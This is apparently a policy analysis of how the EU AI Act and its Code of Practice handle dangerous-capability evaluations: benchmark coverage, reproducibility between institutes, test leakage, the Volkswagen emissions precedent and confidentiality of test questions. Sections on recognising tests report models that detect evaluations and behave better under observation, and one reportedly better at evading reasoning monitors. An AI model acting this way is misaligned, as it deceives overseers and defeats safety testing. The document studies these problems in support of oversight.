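A precise score is of little use to a regulator if the questions don't cover the relevant risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined whether widely used public benchmarks cover the risks in the Code. They reviewed public documents from five large developers, selected five of the benchmarks the companies used that seemed relevant to the Code, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions written by experts. The six benchmarks had 194,955 questions in total, more than half of them from MMLU, which contains exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

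The researchers then sorted the questions by the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies from the Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and the researchers tried three language models as judges on the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers used it to sort the full set, and a question could count towards several categories.

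| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Ability to operate autonomously | 5 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |
| Ability to self-replicate or self-improve | 0 |
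| Ability to automate AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the Code's four main risks. By their count, 88.2% of the questions related to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% to cyberattacks and 0.4% to loss of control. The figure for manipulation is misleadingly high, because it includes every question that the judge linked to hallucination or bias. Many of those are ordinary factual questions, which a model may get wrong only because it lacks the information. Questions that directly test manipulation, persuasion or deception make up about 0.3% of the total.

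The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The judge made some mistakes, a few totals differ slightly between the paper's tables, and the researchers had to assign capabilities to risks themselves because the Code doesn't. They also left out confidential tests and many specialised ones. Their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but these weren't among the six benchmarks. The results are good evidence that a company can't meet its duties by reporting scores on popular general benchmarks, but poor evidence about how much companies test for dangerous abilities in private.

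Evaluators have filled some of the gaps since then. DualChem covers dual-use chemistry, for example, and UK AISI's cyber ranges test whole attacks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public index built around the Code's four main risks. The index covers 18 models and uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Because models may have seen the published questions in training, it scores them only on four altered versions of each item. The alterations include changes to the wording or framing and a simulated situation in which the model faces pressure to complete a task. In a blind check, a human rater judged that 83% of the sampled changes had preserved the original harm.

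Readers of the index can choose between a model's average score and a worst-case score, which counts only its least safe response to each item. Worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower. Some of that gap may come from chance. If a model responds safely 90% of the time in each of five independent conditions, its average is 90%, but the chance that all five responses are safe is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The worst-case score is still useful for judging the danger from an attacker who can keep rewording a request. But a regulator that used it to set a limit would have to fix the number of versions of each item, since adding more would lower every imperfect model's score.

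The index comes closer to the Code's categories than the six benchmarks did, but it mainly measures how models behave when they face harmful requests or situations. It uses a separate measure of general ability to account for what models can do, but that measure can't show whether a particular model could copy itself or evade oversight. Emmerson and colleagues state that the index isn't a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. Readers may miss this. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

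### Does "state of the art" tell companies what to do?

The gaps in existing tests help explain why Article 55 refers to the state of the art instead of listing the tests that companies must run. Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance* that lawmakers kept the Act's wording broad so that it wouldn't become outdated. European standards bodies would normally supply the details, but their work can take years, so the Code provides them for now.

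This wording can let new research change what regulators enforce. Suppose a university team discovers that a notes file raises virology scores by ten points in most models, and two other teams confirm it. If the law had fixed a list of methods in 2025, companies could ignore the discovery until somebody amended the list. Under a duty to use the state of the art, the AI Office could soon expect every company to try the notes file. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes a recital with a similar aim, which acknowledges that finding the best methods is still "an evolving challenge" and encourages companies to advance them.

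The same flexibility makes the duty hard to follow. A company that finished its virology tests in March would want to know whether a method published in February already counted, and whether one unconfirmed paper was enough. Article 55 also requires protocols to be both standardised and state of the art, but a method usually becomes standard only after many people have used it for some time. The European Commission promises signatories of the Code greater predictability because enforcement will focus on whether they adhere to it. But the Code also requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so signing it doesn't remove the uncertainty.

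Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine what qualifies, how to settle competing claims or when to update what regulators expect. They argue that researchers, civil society and independent experts should help to establish the state of the art, so that it doesn't depend on companies' practice alone. They propose three criteria for a method:

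- **Availability:** companies can actually use it.
- **Proportionality:** its benefits justify the burden.
- **Verifiability:** independent experts can check the claims made for it.

The notes file would easily meet all three. A year-long trial with hundreds of novices might fail on proportionality, although a severe enough risk could justify it. Under the proposal, anyone could submit evidence for a new method, and the AI Office would assess it, with help from the Scientific Panel if needed. The Future Society (2026), which co-wrote the memo, also recommends a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

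A register would give companies a much clearer idea of which methods to use. But companies might treat it as a complete list and stop looking for better methods, especially if the office was slow to update it. It also wouldn't specify how much evidence each method has to produce. A company could use the best available elicitation on 50 questions and still learn very little, so a register would also need rules on sample size and error.

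The AI Office could supply those rules without new legislation. The European Commission says that the office may issue guidance to clarify concepts in the Code, and that it will review the Code at least every two years. Guidance on Appendix 2.2 would have to state how large a rise in scores is harmless, what risk of error is acceptable and which side loses when a test is too small to be conclusive. It would also have to set a cut-off date for the state of the art, so that companies knew which discoveries applied to a test already under way.

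Two experiments could show whether the present wording is good enough. In the first, several qualified teams would separately read the same Model Reports and judge whether the evaluations were state of the art. Companies could probably work out what the law requires of them if the teams mostly agreed, but would have good grounds for complaint if the teams often disagreed. In the second, testers would apply Appendix 2.2 to pairs of models with a known difference, such as one model before and after extra training in virology, and count how often the more dangerous version passed.

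## Should the test stay the same?

Suppose the AI Office tests one company's model in March with the 200 virology questions and a rival's model in September with 200 new ones. Both models score 72%, and both companies have promised extra safeguards for models that score above 65%. The rival objects that the September questions were easier and that its model would have scored below 65% in March. The office could have avoided this objection by reusing the March questions. But by September the rival's model might have been trained on those questions, in which case its score would partly reflect memorization.

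A compliance test should stay fixed so that companies are treated equally and those using their right to appeal can repeat what the office did. A research test needs to change because fixed questions leak into training data and become too easy for the best models. A model may also recognise the questions as a test and behave differently.

### Two duties that pull apart

The Code contains both demands. It requires evaluations to be reproducible, which in the text Zacherl quotes means getting consistent results from the same data, techniques, code and test conditions. As evidence, a company may point to an independent repeat, the release of its materials to the AI Office, a successful peer review, or its use of publicly available interfaces, technical standards and tools.

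A company can therefore show that its test is reproducible even if nobody has repeated it. A team that repeats the test with the same code will also repeat any mistake in that code.

Measure 7.6, by contrast, requires a company to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. The Code's examples include a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods, new tools for the model, a serious incident and a near miss. The company must base the update on a full assessment and add a changelog that explains what changed and why, with a version number and date.

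A company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It may skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The duty to respond to better methods has no such exceptions, so a company can't keep relying on an old test just because its model hasn't changed.

Suppose a company tests its model in March without a notes file and reports a virology score of 60%. In May, several teams show that the file raises most models' scores by ten points. The company tests again with the file and reports 70%. The March result is still reproducible, since anyone who runs the March code on the same model will get about 60%, but it is no longer a good reason to call the risk acceptable.

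A rival that also tested in March has the same duty to update, but Measure 7.6 allows "a reasonable amount of time", and the rival may argue that the improvement is not material. For some months the office could have two reports that used different methods, with one company above its tier and the other below. The changelog would explain the difference, but the office would still not know what the rival's model would score with the file.

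### How a fixed test wears out

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes several ways a benchmark score can rise while the ability it represents remains uncertain. These include saturation and contamination, the leakage of test questions into training data.

Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 were highly or very highly saturated. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, so a regulator that replaced its tests every two years could still find many of them saturated.

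Leakage is a problem for both researchers and regulators, but saturation is a bigger problem for researchers. If the best models all score 95% on a test, researchers can't use it to tell which of them is stronger, but regulators can still use it to check whether a weaker model has passed 65%.

### What happened when institutes repeated a test

The International Network has published three joint testing exercises, and they give some idea of how well a result travels from one laboratory to another. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on two public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of mathematics problems for schoolchildren, and SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension with some questions that have no answer. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results:

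| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The Singaporean and American teams gave the model the same eight worked examples on GSM8K, but their scores differed by 6.5 points. The three institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how long the model could reason. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American score.

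The gap on SQuAD2.0 was wider, and debugging could not close it because it came from the teams' different instructions, not from a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving detailed instructions, while the other two teams had given only basic ones. A researcher can report all three scores as a range, as the institutes suggested, but a regulator with a tier at 80% would have to decide which set of instructions counted.

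The Network's members knew that both benchmarks were probably saturated but used them anyway to study the process of joint testing. The differences might be larger on harder tasks, where a model can fail in more ways.

In the second exercise, in February 2025, the Network tested two open models in ten languages. Singapore ran all the multilingual tests, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to check whether the computing set-up affected the results. For the cybersecurity tests, members agreed on the instructions in advance. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved them time reconciling results. But using the same method can also hide errors. If all three institutes in the pilot had started with Singapore's software, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 90% and never found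 the fault.

Graders caused disagreement too. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that an AI model acting as judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Some Korean human reviewers also changed their minds when they looked at the same response again, and a French and an English grader reached different verdicts on answers with similar content. A company and a regulator could therefore run the same code on the same model and still disagree about what the model had done.

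The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. In the cybersecurity part, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on 119 hacking tasks from the benchmarks Cybench and Intercode. All three began with the same settings and ten attempts per task, then each varied different settings. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect overall. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's. (The detailed analysis and the summary are inconsistent about which model was which.) If models differ in this way, identical settings may favour one company's model over another's.

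In the exercise, results also varied between attempts within a single set-up. On Intercode, one model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other did so on 39. Trying each of those tasks only once would have measured luck as well as skill. Uncertainty about the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so going from five attempts to ten added little.

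Some failures were repeatable but misleading. Both models failed one Intercode task in all ten attempts. In a transcript that the testers examined, the model had tried to download a file and the test environment had blocked it, although the file opened normally in a web browser. In another task, the instructions named the wrong file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A better model might have worked around these faults, but if the test stayed unchanged, it would keep underestimating models.

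The evidence comes from few laboratories. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of every member institute and found no published exercise after the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running the models in any of the three. The AI Office did run models in the third, and the paper cites it as an example of a body that runs tests others designed. An office can repeat a test without designing it, but one that also has to replace tests that no longer work must be able to design or commission new ones.

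### Ten runs or a second laboratory?

An illustrative case shows why repeating a test in one place is not enough. Suppose a model's score varies by 2 points between runs in the same laboratory and by 6 points between laboratories, with both figures given as standard deviations. If each of k laboratories runs the test n times, the standard error of the average score is

√(6²/k + 2²/(k × n)).

| Laboratories | Runs in each | Uncertainty (points) |
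|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 |

Running the test ten times in one laboratory barely reduces the uncertainty, and ninety more runs make no visible difference. Adding a second laboratory cuts it from about 6.0 points to about 4.3. A company that looked only at its own ten runs would calculate an uncertainty of 2/√10, or about 0.6 points, understating the real uncertainty by a factor of nearly ten.

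The 6 points are an assumption, but a plausible one. In the pilot, the standard deviation between the three institutes was about 4.7 points on SQuAD2.0. On GSM8K it was about 3.4 points before debugging and 0.9 after. Three institutes are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop on GSM8K shows that laboratories can remove much of the variation once they find its cause.

The formula also assumes that the laboratories make their choices independently. Two laboratories that use the same code may agree closely but share the same error. The Code's definition of reproducibility requires agreement under the same code and conditions, so a company could satisfy it and still learn little about the 6 points. To estimate them, the AI Office would need a second team to build its own version of the test from a written description.

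### When the model recognises the test

A second laboratory doesn't help if the model behaves differently whenever it detects a test. The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's ability to detect whether it is being evaluated.

The International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*, found that some models can already distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), found that the model showed more signs of knowing when testers were evaluating it and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.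 This evasion makes it harder to investigate whether a model has noticed a test, because its written reasoning is one of the main places where testers look for signs of that.

A model can recognise a test without the result changing. GPT-6.2 Astra took over UK AISI's Zero Energy network in every run, so if it recognised the network as a simulation, that didn't stop it from succeeding. The risk of a misleading result is greater in tests of what a model tends to do, because a model that behaves well only under observation will look safe.

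Suppose a model helps with 20% of harmful requests in ordinary use but with only 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine out of ten items in a fixed test, the testers will measure

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

Every laboratory that repeats the test will get about the same figure, even though it is too low by a factor of five. If new items are added so that the model recognises only half of the items in the test, the measured rate rises to 11%. That is still too low, but testers could tell from the gap between 3.8% and 11% that something was wrong, and they could find that gap only by changing the test.

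Realistic tasks may also help. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* recommends designing tasks and tools that resemble real ones, partly because models may then be less likely to detect a simulation. But testers can't make a dangerous task completely realistic. The Network's tools for the fraud and data-leak tests in that exercise only simulated their actions, because tools that really sent money or passwords could have caused harm.

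### The Volkswagen precedent

Regulators have previously dealt with a product that detected when it was being tested. For many years, American and European officials measured car emissions mainly in laboratories, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. Publishing the pattern meant that any competent laboratory could repeat the test, but also that any carmaker could predict it.

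In 2014, Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work. The team drove the cars on ordinary roads in California with portable instruments on board. The American limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded it by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Volkswagen Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, although both had passed when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, was generally at or below the limit.

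The road tests gave California's regulator a reason to investigate, though they did not prove that anybody had cheated. The regulator spent more than a year testing the cars and questioning Volkswagen. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company's software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect the official test. The software switched on the full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where emissions reached up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

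The EU kept a laboratory test, with a more realistic driving pattern, and added a road test for new types of car from September 2017. The rules specify the road test's length, temperature range and mix of urban, rural and motorway driving, but not its exact route. A road test is less repeatable, so the EU allowed a margin. Diesel cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. From 2020, the multiple for new types fell to 1.43, which allowed for the error of portable instruments, and the EU later reduced it again. Since September 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

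This is a useful model for the AI Office in one respect, because the EU accepted a wider margin of error in return for a test that was harder to recognise. The comparison fails in other respects. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected the test, and investigators could look for that software. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no such instructions to find and nobody to blame. Unlike nitrogen oxides, skill in virology also has no agreed unit of measurement.

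The road test has no close equivalent for a model's most dangerous abilities. It measures a car in ordinary use, but nobody can wait for people to build weapons to find out whether a model helps them. Monitoring a model's ordinary use comes closest. It could show that the model refuses fewer harmful requests from the public than it did in tests, but it provides little information about rare, skilled attackers.

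### Keeping questions secret

Holding some questions back is the simplest protection against leakage. SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities before release, keeps some sets of tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares. A model that did much better on the shared tasks would probably have had some exposure to them. SecureBio also adds canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that make leaked copies easy to find. It reports only summary scores to companies, so that they can't work out which tasks to train on.

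A held-out test can still leak while testers are using it, because the questions usually have to pass through the company's computers. The Code bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission, but someone has to check that companies comply. Keeping the questions secret also makes a finding harder to challenge, which raises the question of who may see them. Secrecy does little to stop a model from detecting that it is being tested, because a question can sound like a test even if the model has never seen it before.

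### Changing the questions but not the specification

The EU's road test suggests a different remedy. A regulator could fix a test's topics, mix of difficulty and scoring rules, but use new questions each time. Companies would know what the test covered without knowing the questions. Ulurmak and Kurban mention a benchmark, LiveBench, that does something similar by drawing its questions from recent sources.

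This again raises the rival's complaint that the September questions were easier. The office could answer it by giving both sets to older reference models. If these scored 60% on the March questions and 64% on the September ones, the new set would be about 4 points easier. The rival's 72% would then correspond to roughly 68% in March, still above the 65% tier. The office would need repeated runs and several reference models, because a set that is easier for one model may be harder for another.

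New questions also introduce new faults. The wrong file name in Intercode remained in a public benchmark that many people could examine. A new set of tasks would have had far less scrutiny, so the office would have to try out each set before using it in a case. Rotating the questions doesn't help when the specification is out of date, for instance because it doesn't allow a notes file.

### Locking each version

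A version-locked test stays the same until a revision date that the regulator announces in advance. Every company that reports during, say, a six-month period uses the same version, and the regulator keeps old versions so that a court or an expert can run them again. Ulurmak and Kurban's research agenda includes version-locked panels that would track models over time.

The method works only if somebody runs the old and new versions of the test on the same model. Suppose a company's old model scores 60% on the spring version and its new model scores 74% on the autumn version, which allows a notes file. If the old model scores 70% on the autumn version, only 4 of the 14 points gained come from the new model. Measure 7.6 requires a changelog, which would mention the notes file, but it doesn't require running the old model on the new version. The AI Office could ask for that run in guidance.

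Scheduled revision is slow, however. UK AISI's view of Claude Mythos Preview changed within weeks, and a company that learns of a better method can't wait for the next version of the test if its case for releasing the model no longer holds. A locked test therefore can't be the only test. The office could use the current version to compare companies, and investigate when any other test gives a surprising result, as California's regulator did with the road tests.

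Combining remedies seems better than relying on any single one. The office would lock the specification, scoring and software for a fixed period, but rotate the questions and keep some secret. This protects equal treatment and slows leakage. It protects least against a model that recognises tests in general, so the office would have to rely on varied, open-ended testing for that, though the results are harder to repeat.

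### What would settle the point

Evaluators could find out by experiment how long a test can safely stay the same. Several institutes would each build the test from the same written specification and run it many times on the same models. This would replace the assumed figures of 2 and 6 points with measurements, and show how much variation between laboratories remained after they had compared their code. None of the Network's three exercises was designed to separate variation between laboratories from variation between repeated runs.

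The institutes would then test new models every three months for a year or two, using half fixed questions and half fresh ones. If scores on both halves rose together, a yearly revision would probably be enough. If scores on the fixed half rose above those on the fresh half within a few months, companies could not rely on a locked set of questions for long, and the AI Office would have to rotate them. A third group of tasks, built to resemble ordinary use, would help detect models that behave well only when they notice a test. If models regularly behaved worse on those tasks than on either set of questions, rotating the questions would not be enough, and the office would need something closer to a road test to trust a good result.

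## Who may see the tests and the results?

Suppose one of the 200 virology questions asks why a particular virus culture keeps dying, and the answer comes from the virologists' own laboratory experience. If both were published, an attacker could learn from them and developers could train models on them. But if only the testing team sees them, no outsider can check whether the answer is right.

A research institute can keep its test questions secret, publish the scores and let readers decide how far to trust them. But if a regulator uses a score against a company, it must let the company defend itself, and the company's lawyers will want to see the test questions.

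### Different secrets for different readers

An evaluator can disclose the test items, the method and the results to the tested company, other evaluators (including regulators) or the public. ISED advises evaluators to be as open as possible by default, and to decide what to withhold according to who will read it. The table combines that advice with SecureBio's practice.

| | Tested company | Other evaluators | Public |
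|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Mostly withheld, because the company could train on them | Shared with vetted people who need them | Withheld if dangerous or needed for future tests |
| Method | Shared, including attacks that worked | Shared, with controls on dangerous details | Shared without usable attacks |
| Results | Shared, including weaknesses to fix | Shared in detail | Scores, margins of error and limitations |

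A single label such as "confidential" would therefore be of little use. If testers find a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards), the developer needs the details to fix it. But the developer should not have question 57, which another institute could use safely.

When evaluators can't publish dangerous questions, ISED recommends that they explain how they created and checked them, and perhaps add artificial examples. If evaluators publish even some of the real questions, developers can use them to generate similar training data. ISED concludes that only withholding a large proportion of a test will substantially reduce contamination.

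*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it analysed left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to the model. These details would rarely help an attacker, so security rarely justifies omitting them.

### What the AI Office and the public receive

If a company writes question 57 for its own full assessment, the AI Office can see it. Measure 7.7, as Zacherl reproduces it, requires the company to give the office its Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The report must describe the tests but need not list every question. It includes five random samples, so question 57 has a 2.5% chance (5 in 200) of being among them, though the office can ask for more samples.

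Article 78 of the AI Act requires the office to keep what it receives confidential. According to the Code's transparency chapter, this duty protects trade secrets and other business information in particular, and requires adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's implementing regulation binds outside experts appointed by the Commission to the same duty and to the EU's general rule of professional secrecy. The Commission must also assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them.

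It is less clear how the office would see question 57 if an independent evaluator had written it and kept it from the company. The company can't provide samples of questions it has never seen. The Code lets external evaluators send a description of their access and resources directly to the office, but it doesn't mention sending samples that way. The office could ask evaluators to send both.

The public has no right to see the test questions and might not learn the results either. Under Measure 10.2, a company must publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but the company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe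 or safer".

From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### What an accused company may see

The conflict is greatest when the AI Office writes question 57 itself and uses it in an Article 92 evaluation. During the test, the Commission can require the company to turn off any logging of the Commission's access to the model, so the company need not learn the questions at this stage.

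Suppose the model scores 70%, the company had reported 60%, and the Commission sends preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. Article 7 of the implementing regulation gives the company at least 21 days to reply. An earlier draft allowed only 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence.

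Even 21 days is short for a technical defence. The Code gives 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, as an example of enough time for most evaluations. A company that wanted to run a new test might have a week less, and would still have to write its reply. It can ask for an extension, and the Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

The company can also ask to see the file once it has the preliminary findings. Article 8 distinguishes between the company's own staff and the outsiders it hires:

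- **The company** receives every document that the findings mention, but the Commission removes business secrets and other confidential information.
- **Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts** can normally read all the documents on the file without redactions, under terms that the Commission sets.

Neither group has a right to the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the Scientific Panel.

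The accused company must give the Commission the names of its outside experts in advance, and none of them may be its employees. The experts may not reveal what they read to anyone who hasn't signed the terms, including the company that hired them. The Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents at the Commission's premises. If an expert takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, both the expert and the accused company must inform the Commission.

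Under these rules, a virologist working for the defence could read question 57, decide that the official answer was wrong, and explain why to the Commission, but the virologist could not describe the question to the company's own scientists. A request to show the company a redacted version, or to give another expert access, would have to reach the Commission within a week. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, where access is indispensable to the defence.

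In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts. It must first decide that the harm to whoever submitted the document would outweigh its importance to the defence.

Under Article 9, the Commission may ask people who supply documents to mark what is confidential, justify each claim and provide a redacted version with a short description of every removal. If they don't, it may treat the material as not confidential. If SecureBio had supplied question 57, for example, it might have to explain why the question should stay secret. The Commission could still find an overriding interest in disclosing it. SecureBio would have a week to object, after which the Commission could order disclosure in a reasoned decision.

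### Do these rules suit secret tests?

The procedure seems well suited to commercial secrets, such as a rival's prices or source code, but it is less suited to dangerous or reusable test questions, for three reasons.

One problem is that Article 8 ties withholding a document from the experts to harm to the party that submitted it. A leak of question 57 might do little harm to its author but help an attacker, or spoil the test for every other evaluator. If the office wrote the question itself, it is unclear whether there is a submitting party.

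The Commission might instead treat its questions as internal documents, which the company has no right to see. But Article 8 lets the Commission disclose and use information that it needs to prove an infringement. If the Commission relies on the 70% score as proof, the company will argue that the questions behind it are evidence. If the Commission refused to show them, it would risk being unable to use the score in court.

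The company could also see the test questions if its outside experts repeat the test. To check the score, they would have to put question 57 to the model, which usually runs on servers the company controls. The Commission can demand that the company turn off logging for the Commission's own access, but the regulation includes no equivalent for the experts. The Commission might be able to arrange something similar when it sets the terms of disclosure.

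None of this appears to have come up in a public case. The regulation took effect in August 2026, and as of early December there is no public sign that the Commission has sent preliminary findings to any provider under the Act. It is therefore unknown whether the EU's courts would accept a finding based on test questions the company had never seen.

American courts have faced a similar problem with other assessment tools, and their decisions differ. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a dispute over a tool that calculated budgets under Medicaid, the public health programme. The court ordered full access, including to a standard questionnaire that supplied some of the tool's data. The claimants received the questionnaire under a protective order, which restricted how they could use or share it. In a case about COMPAS, a tool that estimates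 whether an offender will reoffend, the court did not order further disclosure of the algorithm. These cases don't bind EU courts, but the Medicaid case shows that a court can give one side a confidential test without making it public.

### Would a sample of the questions be enough?

The Commission could try to limit the risk by showing the company's experts only some of the questions. In the earlier example, ten wrong entries in the answer key raised the model's score from 65% to 70%. Correcting all ten would free the company from its promise of extra safeguards. But if the experts saw only five of those questions, correcting them would leave the score at 67.5%, which is still high enough to require the safeguards.

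A random sample of 50 questions would almost certainly include at least one mistake. But the experts would expect to find only two or three, and would have to estimate the total from those. The standard error of that estimate is

200 × √((0.05 × 0.95 / 50) × (150 / 199)) ≈ 5.4 questions.

Working from a sample, the experts could easily estimate five or fifteen wrong entries when the real number was ten. They could show that the answer key has errors, but not whether those errors change the outcome. In a case this close to the threshold, a fair defence needs experts who can read all 200 questions.

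### What the British and American institutes publish

UK AISI and CAISI don't have to show a company the evidence against it, because they don't accuse companies of breaking the law. If UK AISI wrote question 57, it could keep the question secret, tell the developer about any weakness it found, and publish an overall score. Readers of its early microbiology study could see how fast accuracy was rising without seeing the questions, which made the study a useful public warning.

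The institutes have not agreed on how much to publish. UK AISI's February 2026 account of the International Network's discussions describes a tension between being open about methods and preventing others from reproducing dangerous abilities. The tension is weaker for harmless abilities. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

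At CAISI, question 57 might be classified, and an official from another American department who took part in the test might see a question that a British or European tester could not. The results may also stay secret. When NIST announced CAISI's new agreements with developers in May, it gave no scores for the evaluations the centre had completed.

CAISI publishes detailed results for some models, including scores on its private PortBench benchmark and a description of the tasks. But its reports on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all concern Chinese models. Developers who sign agreements with CAISI have confidential information to protect, and the US government has an interest in how American models compare with foreign ones. Someone who read only these reports would learn more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of unreleased American ones.

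American secrecy could also limit what the AI Office sees. If a US company learned something from a classified CAISI test, national security law might require it to remove that information from its Model Report, and Measure 7.7 would allow the redaction. The Code partly provides for this by listing "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its methods. In these evaluations, testers use safer tasks that require similar skills.

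UK AISI's April report on Claude Mythos Preview shows how much an institute can publish without revealing the test itself. The table compares the report with the minimum that Measure 10.2 sets for a company's public summary.

| | UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview | Minimum for a public summary under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Types of task, and an outline of the 32-step attack | No set level of detail |
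| Effort | Ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each | No set level of detail |
| Results | Three complete attacks, and 22 steps on average | A high-level description |
| Limitations | No defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms | No set level of detail |
| Safeguards | Not the purpose of the test | A high-level description |

Companies can publish much more than the minimum, and some already release long reports on their models. The comparison also favours UK AISI because its report covered one kind of risk, while a Model Report has to cover at least four. Even so, the public could judge the strength of UK AISI's evidence from its report. A summary that met only the Code's minimum would not let them judge a company's evidence, so they would have to rely on the judgement of the AI Office, which would have the full report.

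### Can a company delay or censor an outside evaluator?

Outside evaluators can publish what a company's own summary leaves out, provided the company can't stop them. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". A company may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing its models or publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules. For example, they must follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings.

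A delay of 30 business days, about six weeks, gives a company time to fix a jailbreak before attackers read about it. It could also keep the public from learning about a serious weakness while many people are using the model. The Code allows a longer delay when "exceptionally necessary", for instance if publication would materially increase a systemic risk. The company would probably be the first to judge whether a longer delay is necessary, and it has an obvious interest in the outcome.

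The 30-day limit applies to testing after release. For external evaluations before release, Measure 7.4 requires the company to include any available reports in its Model Report, while respecting confidentiality and letting the evaluators control the publication of their findings. Companies also have more freedom to study tests run after release. They may analyse the results to assess and reduce risks, but they need the evaluators' permission to train on the questions or the model's answers.

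The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, has a standard for evaluators called AEF-1. Adan and colleagues explain that it sets minimum conditions for access, resources, freedom of analysis and transparency about methods. SecureBio, which helped to develop the standard, has described how it applies the rules on redaction:

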